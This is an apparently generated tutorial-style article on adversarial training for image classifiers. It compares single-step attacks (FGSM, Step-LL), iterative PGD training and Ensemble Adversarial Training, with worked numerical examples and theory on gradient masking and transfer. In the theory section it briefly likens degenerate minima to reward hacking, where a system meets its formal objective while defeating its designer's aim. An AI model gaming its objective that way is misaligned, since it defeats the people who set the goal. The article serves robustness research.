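# Adversarial training on transferred single-step attacks, compared with iterative adversarial training

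## Adversarial examples and the attacks used in training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but very small changes to the pixels can make them fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after they shifted the pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, within a small fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that random noise does far less harm, even when it is much larger.

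An adversarial example computed on one network often fools other networks, including some with a different design or different training images. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker can prepare an attack without seeing the target network.

Adversarial training is the usual defence, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as the most widely studied family of defences. During training, the developer generates adversarial examples and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Methods differ mainly in how they generate the examples and how much computation that takes.

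### The objective

A classifier f_θ with parameters θ takes an image x, whose correct label is y. The loss L(f_θ(x), y) measures how badly the classifier does on that image. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts θ until the average loss is low.

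The altered image is x + δ, and the attacker must keep ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. The attacker can therefore change every pixel value at once by up to ε in either direction, so the allowed images fill a box around x. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and its value depends on the pixel scale. Some authors use grey levels from 0 to 255 and others rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 16 in one paper is about 16/256 in another. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the common budget of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the box is a crude model of a real attacker, but they argue that a network that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too.

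Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization searches the box for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which produces the worst-case input. The outer minimization fits the parameters to these worst-case inputs. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in the box, so no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label.

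The loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, and for networks of useful size, no known method can generally guarantee finding the highest one. Training therefore uses the output of an attack in place of the maximum. At each update, the developer runs the attack on a batch of images using the current network, then changes θ to lower the loss on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at an exact inner maximizer gives a direction that improves the whole objective. Real networks are not smooth and real attacks find only approximate maximizers, so the theorem is more of a motivation than a proof, though the loss on adversarial examples did fall steadily in their experiments. If the attack returns points far from the worst case, a low training loss is very weak evidence that the maximum is also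 low.

Training recipes also differ in how much clean data they keep. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the losses on clean and adversarial examples equal weight. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone.

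### Four attacks and their cost

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, dates from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. FGSM needs one gradient, which back-propagation computes.

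Step-LL, the single-step least-likely class method, aims at a wrong class instead. Let y_LL be the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for x. Then

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y_LL))

The sign is negative because lowering the loss for y_LL raises that class's probability. This too takes one gradient. Targeting a very different class helps on ImageNet, where many classes are similar and an attack that only moves away from the correct class may just change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Step-LL also avoids a problem that Kurakin and colleagues found in training. When they trained on FGSM examples, the network became more accurate on those than on clean images, apparently because a perturbation computed from the correct label contains a recognisable trace of that label. They called this effect label leaking. It disappeared with attacks that do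 not use the correct label, and they chose Step-LL.

I-FGSM, which its inventors called the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM with a small step α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(xₜ), y)) }

Clip moves any pixel value outside the box back to its edge. In the physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of one grey level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which requires 5 gradient computations at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16.

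Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point in the box. Carlini and colleagues regard the two methods as nearly identical apart from that start. Training on PGD examples dates from a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.

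| Attack | Starting point | Direction | Gradients per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the image | up the loss for the correct class | 1 |
| Step-LL | the image | down the loss for the least likely class | 1 |
| I-FGSM | the image | as FGSM, recomputed at every step | one per step |
| PGD | a random point in the box | as I-FGSM | one per step, for each start |

The parameter update needs one gradient computation in addition to those used by the attack. Training therefore takes two gradient computations per batch with FGSM, eight with 7-step PGD, and 41 with 40-step PGD. The extra computation is rarely a problem on MNIST, but Kurakin and colleagues spread their ImageNet runs over 50 machines even with a single-step attack.

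### When one step is enough

Suppose the loss is linear in the perturbation, with gradient g = (2, −1, 0.5) on an image of three pixels, and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. No other perturbation within the limit raises it more, because pixel i can add at most ε|gᵢ| and FGSM reaches this maximum at every pixel. In general the rise is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g, here 3.5. A step along the gradient itself, scaled down to stay within the limit, would be (0.1, −0.05, 0.025) and would raise the loss by only about 0.26.

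The same sum explains why tiny changes have such a large effect. With n pixel values and an average gradient entry of size m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the size of the image while ε stays fixed. Random noise produces no rise on average because its contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, for which it is exact because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score. Their model's error rate in distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when they applied FGSM at ε = 0.25.

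When the loss is curved, FGSM can lower it instead of raising it. Suppose, again with ε = 0.1, that moving one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 200δ³. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to +0.1, where the loss has fallen by 0.1. The worst case is a rise of 0.1, at δ = −0.1. I-FGSM with steps of 0.01 reaches a local maximum near δ = 0.04 and raises the loss by about 0.027. PGD does the same from most starting points, but about 30% of them are far enough below zero that it moves to −0.1 instead, so ten random restarts find the true maximum about 97% of the time.

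Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. They also found that at small budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD. At large budgets it was not, and networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives further evidence against linearity, reporting that the networks it measured were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. How well a single-step attack works therefore depends on the budget and on the network, which changes during training. Training can even lead to gradient masking,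 in which the network's local gradient misleads the attack while harmful perturbations remain.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the target model's parameters and can compute gradients on it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, also describe two weaker attackers. The non-interactive attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, including any defence, but not its parameters or the random numbers used in training. It carries out a transfer attack by training a source model, computing adversarial examples on that model and giving them to the target. The interactive attacker can also send inputs to the target and see the outputs. If these include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from small differences between them. Such query attacks can be slow, and Carlini and colleagues consider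 it normal for them to need more than 100,000 queries. The term "black-box" is used in different ways. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it by access to the target's outputs, whereas the black-box experiments of Tramèr and colleagues use transfer without queries.

Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to the weaker attackers, but not the reverse. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under 7-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy depended on which model was used to generate the adversarial examples. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

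Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The untargeted goal is easier by definition, so a targeted success rate should not be read as an error rate. However, steering towards a chosen class can be a more effective way to cause errors of any kind. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at ε = 16/255, a normally trained network kept 25.9% accuracy under I-FGSM and 0.7% under the iterated form of Step-LL.

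### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. The error rate is 100% minus the corresponding accuracy. ImageNet figures are usually top-1, meaning the highest-scoring class must be correct; top-5 accuracy also counts cases where the correct class is anywhere in the top five. Any comparison should include both clean and robust accuracy. Across 30 robust ImageNet models, Bunzel found an average clean accuracy of 73.1% and an average robust accuracy of 46.7% at a budget of 4/255. The average clean accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training of the same architectures.

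An attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and stronger attacks lower it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list a large network, Swin-L, trained with 3-step PGD at 4/255. On 1,000 ImageNet images, its accuracy is 79.7% on clean images, 63.9% under 100-step PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks: an untargeted and a targeted variant of PGD, a targeted attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026).

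When a model is tested against several attacks, its worst-case error rate can be computed for the single most effective attack or by choosing the most effective attack for each image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two test images and two attacks, each of which fools the model on a different image. The error rate is 50% under either attack alone, but 100% if the attacker can choose the attack for each image. Goodfellow argues for reporting the per-image figure. Tramèr and colleagues report the highest error rate that any one of 20 transferred attacks achieves on their ImageNet models, so the per-image figure would be the same or higher. The per-image figure is still an average over test images, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that it does not show which inputs are easiest to attack.

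Accuracy figures measured at different attack budgets (ε) are not directly comparable. The box of perturbations allowed at a larger ε contains the box allowed at a smaller one, so worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as ε grows. It does not fall at a fixed rate, so a figure at one budget cannot be rescaled to another. When Kurakin and colleagues used iterated Step-LL to attack an ImageNet network trained on Step-LL examples, its accuracy was 29.1% at ε = 2/255, 7.5% at 4/255, 3.0% at 8/255 and 1.5% at 16/255. This matters particularly on ImageNet, where Tramèr and colleagues tested transferred attacks at 16/256, while recent models such as Swin-L are tested against white-box attacks at 4/255, about a quarter of that budget.

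### The question

Training on iterative attacks requires several gradients for every batch, and when Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet in 2016, they gained no robustness from it. The following year, Tramèr and colleagues proposed Ensemble Adversarial Training, which needs less computation. It adds to the training data single-step examples computed on other, already trained networks. They reasoned that because adversarial examples transfer between models, these examples should approximate the solution of the inner maximization, and the network being trained cannot influence how strong they are. Each example takes one gradient, which the developer can compute in advance. Can these examples replace iterative ones, and if so, against which attackers?

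## How training on transferred single-step examples works

Ensemble Adversarial Training, introduced by Tramèr and colleagues, keeps most of the recipe that Kurakin and colleagues used on ImageNet in 2016 but changes where the adversarial examples come from. Kurakin and colleagues computed every example on the network they were training.

### The 2016 recipe

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. At every training step, they replaced half of the 32 images in each machine's batch with Step-LL examples computed from those images using the network's current parameters. They used only clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 steps, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network.

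The loss for a batch of m images, k of them adversarial, was

Loss = [ Σ_clean L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ_adv L(f_θ(xᵢ_adv), yᵢ) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

with m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The factor λ makes each adversarial image count 0.3 times as much as a clean one, and the denominator turns the sum into a weighted average. Here the denominator is 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so the adversarial half of the batch carries only 23% of the weight. If the average loss is 1 on the clean images and 3 on the adversarial ones, the batch loss is (16 + 14.4)/20.8, or about 1.46. Equal weights would give 2.

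The choice of k = 16 was a compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy on adversarial examples. In a separate set of runs, Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32 and tested each network on Step-LL examples at 16/255. Accuracy on these examples was 65.8% with 4 adversarial images, 75.4% with 16 and 75.8% with 32. Clean accuracy was 78.3%, 77.6% and 76.3%, respectively. Going from 16 to 32 therefore raised accuracy on Step-LL examples by only 0.4 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3.

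Kurakin and colleagues also varied the budget ε, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to perturbations of that size. They drew ε separately for each example from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the interval from 0 to 16 grey levels. The average draw is about 5.8, and roughly 72% of draws fall below 8, so a network "trained at 16" in this way was trained mostly on much smaller perturbations.

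Clean and adversarial images shared a batch because of batch normalization. A batch normalization layer subtracts the batch mean from its inputs, divides by the batch standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. During training it also keeps running averages of these statistics, which it uses at test time instead of the batch's own. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalization for adversarial training on ImageNet and found it important to mix both kinds of image in each batch.

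Later work on iterative attacks casts doubt on that advice. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet using 30-step PGD examples with a budget of 16 grey levels. They tested it with a 2,000-step PGD attack aimed at random target classes. Accuracy under this attack was 20.9% when training batches mixed clean and adversarial images, and 39.2% when training used only adversarial images. It was 38.3% when training included clean images but used separate batch normalization layers for each kind. Xie and Yuille concluded that the statistics of clean and adversarial images differ too much for one set of averages to describe either kind well.

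Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, traced the problem to the normalization layer's learned scale and offset rather than its batch statistics. Their ResNet-50 could share batch statistics without harm, provided that clean and adversarial images each had their own scale and offset. When those were shared as well, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell almost to zero by the end of training. The same happened with layers that normalize each image separately and so use no batch statistics, a result that Xie and Yuille's explanation does not easily explain. Xie and Yuille had found that one such layer worked well, but Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the weaker, targeted attack used in the earlier test.

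Neither experiment used single-step training, so neither measures how a mixed batch affects it. But they do complicate comparisons between methods, because PGD training in the style of Mądry and colleagues uses no clean images, while Ensemble Adversarial Training keeps the half-clean batch. A difference in robustness between networks trained in these two ways may come from the batches as well as the attack.

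### Borrowing examples from other networks

In the 2016 recipe, the network's parameters affect both its predictions and the strength of the examples it trains on, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered two fixes. A stronger attack would require much more computation, and a second network trained to produce perturbations would need careful tuning to keep either network from dominating the other. They chose instead to compute many of the examples on networks that training does not change.

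On ImageNet the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a few networks that have already been trained on the same task. These are the fixed source models, and their parameters stay as they are throughout.
2. Read a batch of images with their correct labels. Tramèr and colleagues used 16 images on each of 50 machines, half the earlier batch size, because the source models had to fit in memory too.
3. Pick one source at random for the whole batch. The candidates are the fixed source models and the network being trained, in its current state.
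4. For half of the images, compute Step-LL examples on that source. The source supplies both the least likely class and the gradient.
5. Put these examples in place of the originals and keep the correct labels. The other half of the batch stays clean.
6. Compute the loss of the network being trained on the mixed batch, and update that network alone.
7. Repeat with a new batch and a new random choice of source.

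Written as a formula, with s for the chosen source, step 4 is

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_s(x), y_LL,s))

where y_LL,s is the source's least likely class. The update in step 6 then lowers L(f_θ(x_adv), y), in which f_θ is the network being trained and y is the correct label. When the draw falls on the network being trained, f_s and f_θ are the same and the step is the one from 2016. Otherwise x_adv does not depend on θ at all.

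The source models must exist before training starts, and *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) counts training them among the method's requirements. Developers working on ImageNet can often download public networks instead. The method also lets developers compute the source models' gradients in advance, though Tramèr and colleagues did not do this in their ImageNet runs.

Three ImageNet networks were trained with this method. In the table, Inception ResNet v2 is a larger design that combines Inception blocks with ResNet shortcut connections. The number after each ResNet's name is its number of layers.

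| Trained network | Fixed source models | Self-generated share of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ens3) | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50 | 1/3 |
| Inception v3 (ens4) | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ens) | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/3 |

In each row, one of the fixed source models has the same architecture as the trained network, but it is a separate copy whose parameters do not change during training. The numbers in "ens3" and "ens4" count the trained network along with the fixed ones. Kurakin's download page for the finished networks, *Adversarially trained ImageNet models*, therefore lists the first two as trained "on ensemble of 3 models" and "on ensemble of 4 models", though they had two and three fixed source models, respectively.

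For testing, Tramèr and colleagues computed attacks on three held-out models that were not used to train any of the three networks: Inception v4, ResNet v1-50 and ResNet v2-101. These models differ from the sources but belong to the same design families, so good results against them would be weaker evidence about attacks from an unrelated architecture.

The published MNIST code of Tramèr and colleagues differs in some details. It keeps the whole clean batch of 64 images, adds an FGSM version of each, and weights the clean and adversarial losses equally. To avoid label leaking, the attack increases the loss for the source model's predicted class rather than the correct label. The code also treats each finished adversarial example as a constant when it updates the network. So even for self-generated examples, the update doesn't account for how the new parameters will change the attack, although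 the next self-generated example is computed with those parameters.

Other researchers have used the name for looser variants. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) uses PGD to generate the examples from a single fixed source model, and none from the model being trained. It trains each batch on either clean images or their adversarial counterparts, chosen at random.

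### One image over several epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set, so the network trains on each photograph once per epoch. This example follows three pixel values from one photograph, (120, 64, 200), through the training of the ens3 network, with ε held at 8 grey levels. The gradient signs below are invented. Step-LL subtracts ε times each sign, so a plus lowers the pixel value by 8 and a minus raises it by 8.

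| Epoch | Source for the batch | Gradient signs | Pixel values used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet v2-50 | (+, −, +) | (112, 72, 192) |
| 2 | none, image in the clean half | – | (120, 64, 200) |
| 3 | fixed Inception v3 | (−, −, +) | (128, 72, 192) |
| 4 | network being trained | (+, +, −) | (112, 56, 208) |
| 5 | ResNet v2-50 | (+, −, +) | (112, 72, 192) |
| 6 | network being trained | (−, +, +) | (128, 56, 192) |

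The correct label is the same in all six epochs. Epochs 1 and 5 give identical pixels because the ResNet has not changed, while epochs 4 and 6 give different pixels because the network being trained has changed. If the developer draws ε at random, as in the 2016 recipe, the size of the perturbation varies, but a fixed source network still shifts each pixel in the same direction. For example, at ε = 3, epoch 5 would give (117, 67, 197).

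Tramèr and colleagues drew the source at random to vary the examples from one epoch to the next. If the sources took turns in a fixed order and the images always came in the same order, an image could be paired with the same source in every epoch.

Even so, the variety of perturbations is limited. The ens3 network trained for about 280 epochs. Half of each batch is adversarial, so on average a photograph appears clean about 140 times and perturbed by each of the three sources about 47 times. Apart from changes such as cropping, each of the two fixed sources perturbs that photograph in the same direction every time. PGD training computes a new perturbation at every visit, using the network's current parameters. Transferred examples don't depend on those parameters, so the network can't weaken them, but they also don't adapt when it becomes robust to them.

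### Why more sources mean fewer self-generated examples

Step 3 chooses with equal probability among the n − 1 fixed source models and the network being trained, so each supplies 1/n of the adversarial examples on average. The network being trained therefore generates a third of them in ens3 training, which uses two fixed models, and a quarter in ens4 training, which uses three. Because half of every batch is clean, these self-generated examples make up a sixth of all images in ens3 training and an eighth in ens4 training, compared with half in the 2016 recipe.

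Adding a source therefore trains the network on a wider range of perturbations from other models, but on fewer computed from its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues report that ens4 is more vulnerable to white-box Step-LL attacks and only slightly more robust to transferred ones. They attribute the greater vulnerability to the smaller share of self-generated perturbations. They conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that the diversity of sources adds little. Their two Inception v3 runs cannot fully separate these effects, because the number of sources and the self-generated share changed together. The method does not require this, since a developer could add sources and still draw the trained network a third of the time.

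### A single classifier at test time

In machine learning, "ensemble" usually means a group of networks that classify an image together. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, studied ensembles of this kind as a defence. With k networks, the combined probability of class y is

p(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ)

If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, the ensemble averages them to 0.65. An attacker with white-box access must make this averaged prediction wrong. Every prediction requires running all k networks.

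Ensemble Adversarial Training produces one network. The source models help to make its training data, and the developer can delete them once training ends. A prediction then takes the same amount of computation as it would from any other network of that architecture. During training, each batch uses the gradient of only one source model.

On CIFAR-10, Grefenstette and colleagues instead attacked the average of two networks with 7 steps of I-FGSM and trained both networks on the resulting examples and clean images. This is iterative adversarial training with the ensemble treated as one model, so the perturbations depend on parameters that are still changing. They found that it gave more robustness than training two networks separately on their own adversarial examples and averaging them afterwards. That result supports adversarial training of a combined classifier, but it is not evidence for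 or against training on examples from fixed networks.

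## Theory: misleading gradients and what borrowed examples can guarantee

Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM as a one-step scheme for the inner maximization. When a developer trains on its output, the objective changes from the worst-case loss to

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x_FGSM), y) ]

Here x_FGSM depends on θ, because FGSM uses the gradient of the network being trained. Cross-entropy is never negative, so any network with an average loss near zero on these examples is near a global minimum of this objective. Tramèr and colleagues observe that, if the architecture is flexible enough, at least two very different kinds of network meet this condition. One is a robust network, whose loss is low everywhere in the box around each image. Another has a high loss somewhere in the box, but its gradient at the image directs FGSM away from that place. They call this second kind a degenerate minimum.

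### A low training loss without robustness

This example uses an image with a single pixel value x and ε = 0.1. The loss takes the values below and is linear between them.

| Pixel value | x − 0.1 | x − 0.01 | x | x + 0.01 | x + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |

Within 0.01 of x, the loss falls as the pixel value rises. FGSM therefore moves the pixel down by the full budget, to x − 0.1, where the loss is 0. The worst case is at x + 0.1, where the loss is 1 and the correct class has a probability of 37%. With equal weight on the clean image and the FGSM example, the training loss is 0.01. A robust network with a loss of 0.01 everywhere in the box has the same training loss, so this objective does not favour it.

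The misleading slope covers only a tenth of the box, but I-FGSM still fails if its steps are much shorter than 0.01, because it climbs from x to the small peak at x − 0.01 and stays there. PGD starts at a random point, which is above x + 0.01 in 45% of runs. From there it climbs to the worst case, so ten restarts find it more than 99% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues designed a single-step attack, R+FGSM, to get past this kind of obstacle. It moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes an FGSM step of the remaining size, ε − α. With α = 0.05, the random move in this example reaches x + 0.05 half the time. The slope there is positive, so the second move reaches x + 0.1.

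The degenerate minimum differs from ordinary overfitting to an attack. A network that had memorised FGSM perturbations would resist them, but they would still fool other networks. At a degenerate minimum, the perturbations themselves are weak, and undefended networks also classify many of the perturbed inputs correctly. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

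A linear classifier is safe because FGSM solves its inner maximization exactly, but a network needs little more flexibility than that to fail. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the failure in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at 10/255. Setting a single filter to zero raised the alignment between gradients at neighbouring points from 0.08 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point the same way.

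The existence of both minima does not determine which one training will reach, and the training loss is little help in telling them apart. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) moved a CIFAR-10 network's weights in a straight line from a robust setting to a collapsed one. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness to 10-step PGD fell by 69–77%.

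### The argument for borrowed examples

Tramèr and colleagues borrow examples from fixed networks to avoid the degenerate minimum. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Adversarial examples transfer between models.
2. An example computed on a source model is therefore a good approximate solution to the target's inner maximization.
3. The network being trained cannot weaken examples from a source whose parameters are fixed.
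4. A low training loss therefore implies more robustness to attacks transferred from some set of models.

The argument for training on transferred single-step examples is much stronger if the aim is only to resist attacks transferred from similar models than if it is to replace iterative training against a white-box attacker. For resisting transferred attacks, the training examples need to resemble those attacks, and it hardly matters whether they are close to the worst case. Examples that replace iterative training must be close to the worst case and stay close as the target model changes.

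### Whether adversarial examples must transfer

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives some theoretical support for borrowing examples. It assumes that images come from a generative model, a function that turns Gaussian random numbers into pictures. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of these images, and no class is too common, the paper proves a lower bound on the probability that some small perturbation fools both. This bound is only 2δ lower than the one for fooling a single classifier, so a 1% disagreement lowers it by two percentage points. The theorem shows that a shared perturbation exists, but an attack computed on one classifier may well find a different one.

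Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested the stronger hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and both vulnerable, adversarial examples computed on one will fool the other. They proved a version of it for perturbations that shift an image along the difference between the average images of two classes, which can be computed without a model. Such a shift can fool any accurate classifier of the form wᵀφ(x) + b, provided that the feature map φ roughly preserves the shift's direction. On MNIST 3s and 7s, a shift of Euclidean length 4 cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which did not meet the condition on φ, fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

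They also built a counterexample showing that vulnerability alone does not guarantee transfer. On the ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of gradient-based adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this artifact, because neither pixel alone carries any information about the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values to tell the digits apart. Both models remained easy to fool. The usual attack worked on the linear model and flipping the signs of the two pixels worked on the quadratic one, but neither perturbation transferred to the other model. Transfer therefore depends on the features that particular models learn from particular data.

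In their MNIST experiments, attacks still transferred after the target was adversarially trained. Along adversarial directions, an undefended source network's decision boundary lay at an average Euclidean distance of 1.64 from the test image. The target's boundary was a further 0.32 from the source's when the target was undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained. Even the larger total, 2.27, is less than half the perturbation length of 5. The first step of the argument is therefore a reasonable empirical assumption on ordinary image data.

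### How close a borrowed example comes to the worst case

Fooling a model requires pushing the loss past the point where the label changes. Solving the inner maximization requires the largest loss in the box. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a way to measure the gap between the two. They approximate the target's loss by a straight line around the image, so a perturbation δ raises it by δ · g_target, where g_target is the target's gradient. FGSM on a source model gives δ = ε · sign(g_source). The first-order gain of the transferred example is therefore

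ε · sign(g_source) · g_target = ε Σᵢ sign(g_source,ᵢ) g_target,ᵢ

The maximum is ε‖g_target‖₁, the gain from FGSM on the target itself. Each pixel where the signs disagree subtracts ε|gᵢ| from the total instead of adding it, which costs 2ε|gᵢ|:

gain = ε ( ‖g_target‖₁ − 2 Σ |g_target,ᵢ| over pixels where the signs disagree )

Suppose the target has the gradient from the earlier three-pixel example, (2, −1, 0.5), and ε is again 0.1, so the maximum gain is 0.35. If the source's gradient has signs (+, −, −), the gain is 0.1 × (2 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

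| Source signs | Target entries with the wrong sign | Gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +) | none | 0.35 | 100% |
| (+, −, −) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 71% |
| (+, +, +) | −1 | 0.15 | 43% |
| (+, +, −) | −1 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 14% |
| (−, −, +) | 2 | −0.05 | −14% |
| (−, +, −) | all | −0.35 | −100% |

One wrong sign on the largest entry reduces the gain more than two wrong signs on the smaller ones. In general, let a be the share of ‖g_target‖₁ that lies on pixels where the signs agree. The transferred example then achieves a fraction 2a − 1 of the maximum gain. This is half the maximum when a is 75%, a fifth when a is 60%, and zero when a is 50%, the average for random signs.

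For perturbations limited in Euclidean length, Demontis and colleagues show that the corresponding fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine can be misleading when the limit is a box, because then only the signs of the source gradient's entries matter. For example, a source gradient of (0.1, −3, −4) has a cosine of only 0.10 with (2, −1, 0.5), but its signs, (+, −, −), achieve 71% of the maximum.

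Step-LL adds another source of disagreement. It uses the signs of the gradient of the source's loss for the least likely class, while the inner maximization concerns the target's loss for the correct class. The gradients of these two losses need not be exact opposites even on a single network, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that Step-LL addresses the maximization only indirectly.

A perturbation that achieves only a low fraction of the maximum gain can still change a label. On an ImageNet network with 268,203 pixel values, the maximum gain is a sum of that many terms, and a modest part of it may be enough to move the image across the decision boundary. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) reports that FGSM fooled networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about 70% of the time when only the 30% of gradient entries with the largest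 magnitudes were guaranteed correct signs. So a high transfer rate is poor evidence that transferred examples come close to the worst case.

Other theoretical results have the same limitation. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on transfer between smooth models, and the bound rises as their gradients become more similar. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that strongly correlated adversarial directions imply transfer, "but not necessarily vice versa". The argument for borrowed examples requires the converse, that successful transfer implies a near-maximal gain, but this implication does not hold.

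### What the target can do about a fixed example

Training itself also makes the approximation worse. Suppose a source always supplies the signs (+, −, −) for a certain image, and training changes the target's gradient there to (1, 0.5, 0.5). The transferred example now has a gain of 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the worst-case gain is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The training loss on this example is as low as on the clean image, but the network is still vulnerable to a different perturbation.

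In this linear picture, each fixed source imposes one condition on the target's gradient at each image, so three sources impose three conditions on a gradient with 268,203 entries. This count does not predict how vulnerable a real network will be, because training on other images also restricts the network, but it shows that a low loss on the transferred examples constrains the gradient very little. PGD training, by contrast, can use a direction in which the network is still vulnerable after the last update to create the next training example.

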